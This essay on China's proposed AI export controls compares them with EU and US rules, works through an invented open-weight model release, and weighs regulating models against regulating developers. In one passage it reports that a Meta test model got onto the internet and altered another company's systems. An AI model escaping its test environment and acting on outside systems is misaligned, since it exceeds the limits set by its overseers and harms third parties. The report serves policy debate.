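On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. From that day until the final list comes into force, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The requirement covers exports already under way.

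ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes China's proposed export rules for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights or other core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if its abilities reach a "global leading" level, which roughly means a top-ten place in some public world ranking. No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached the first threshold, since the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Only four had reached the second, including Kimi K3. The third is much vaguer, because rankings disagree and the draft allows several kinds, including rankings by safety or usage.

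Technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release, stays outside the controls. This protects people who use existing Chinese models, but it doesn't clearly cover the first publication of a new one. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reports that officials have proposed automatic licences for open-source releases and cross-border research, but warns companies not to treat these as exemptions already in force. An automatic licence might be a formality, but the government would still learn of a release in advance, and officials could later attach conditions.

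The consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the list a proposal on 3 December. Meanwhile, developers have to decide whether to register a release. ChinaTalk notes that the form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is unsettled which activities count. Developers also have a reason to publish soon, since a model released before the final rule may already be in the public domain when the rule arrives.

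Unlike the American order against Anthropic, the draft would leave hosted access open to foreigners. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that they could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that only transfers of the technology itself would need approval. The draft seems aimed more at keeping valuable technology and sensitive data in China than at preventing misuse, although it would also ban exports of some tools for writing malicious code.

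China's 2023 rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

### An invented release

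Suppose a collective has members in France, the United States, India and China, with a small non-profit association in France as its coordinator. It trains a model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token, on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

The association chooses the Apache 2.0 licence, and an American member posts a magnet link.

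| Rules | Main threshold | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| US federal review | Voluntary, and apparently closed models only | Not applicable |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | No |
| China's draft list | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters, or a top-ten place | Only if it ranks high enough |

During training, the French association has the most obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, so the association would have to notify the Commission once it knew the run would pass 10²⁵ operations. It might object that the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". That defence is uncertain, because free supply can still be commercial under the Act, and it would be weaker if a sponsor planned to sell access to the model.

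The American members could receive a letter like Anthropic's, ordering them to get a licence before they share unpublished weights with anyone abroad. This could stop a shared training run, because every participant needs a current copy of the weights. The members could argue that export rules exclude fundamental research intended for publication, and a court might have to decide. A Chinese member might have to register before sending listed technology to the others. The company that supplies the computers is the easiest to reach, since a government knows where it is and can threaten its business.

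At publication, the Commission can fine the association if it skipped the required assessment, and order it to take down the link and stop seeding. Such an order wouldn't stop the other seeders. The American who posted the link breaks no federal rule on releasing models, and a court order against posting it would raise the problem of prior restraint.

Nobody runs the torrent swarm, so to regulate hosting a government would have to turn to companies such as Hugging Face, if someone uploads the model there, or to cloud providers. A legislature could ban them from carrying a model that had failed a safety test, but the United States has no such law. A ban would inconvenience most users even with the torrent available, because the weights take up 2 terabytes and few people outside well-funded groups own machines that could run them.

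A Dutch company that builds a customer service product on the model would have duties for its own product, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. It would normally become the model's provider only if it trained the model for another 10²⁵ operations, a third of the original total. But if the collective had clearly excluded the EU from its release, the guidelines would treat the Dutch company as the provider when it put the model on the European market. A collective could therefore pass its duties to its European customers with a sentence in the licence, but it would lose most of those customers.

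An American company could use the model without telling anyone. The proposed disclosure rule concerns Chinese models, and it is unclear whether a few Chinese contributors would make this model Chinese under the rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that a company with export-controlled business can break export rules by how it uses a Chinese model. Running a copy on its own machines would avoid sending controlled information to a foreign host.

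### Rules for the model or for the developer?

MacCarthy argues for regulating models by capability, so that a developer would have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it makes the separate business decision to publish the weights. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the same checks.

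MacCarthy expects two objections. The first is that testing safeguards is pointless if people can remove them. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This understates the difference, since the host of a closed model can watch for such attempts. Worst-case testing like OpenAI's is a better answer. The second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material although some people break the law, and that American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He concedes that foreign hosts are harder to reach and wants an agreement with China. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also argues that policymakers should look to the firms that provide access to models.

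The argument for the volunteers is that these duties assume an organisation with staff, lawyers and a lasting address. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that people on several continents often maintain open projects together, and that broad, unclear controls could break up such groups. A fine of up to €15 million could ruin the French association, whose officers may be unpaid. The next collective might publish anonymously and without a coordinator, which would leave regulators with nobody to ask for test results.

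The strength of this objection depends on the threshold. A model the size of Covenant-72B would need about 23 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ operations. Training the invented model would be far beyond ordinary volunteer work. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training that model would take some 21 million processor-hours, or about $84 million at $4 an hour. A group that can attract that much computing can reasonably be asked to find a small fraction more for testing, even if the computers are donated and cash is short.

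The objection is stronger against duties that continue for years after the release, since volunteers leave and can't see how people use their copies. It will also get stronger as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold, as the Act allows. Lawmakers could ease the burden by making the company that supplies the computers share responsibility for testing before publication, since it knows how large the run is and has a contract it can enforce. But this wouldn't work for a run spread over thousands of strangers' machines, where no supplier is large enough to carry the duty.
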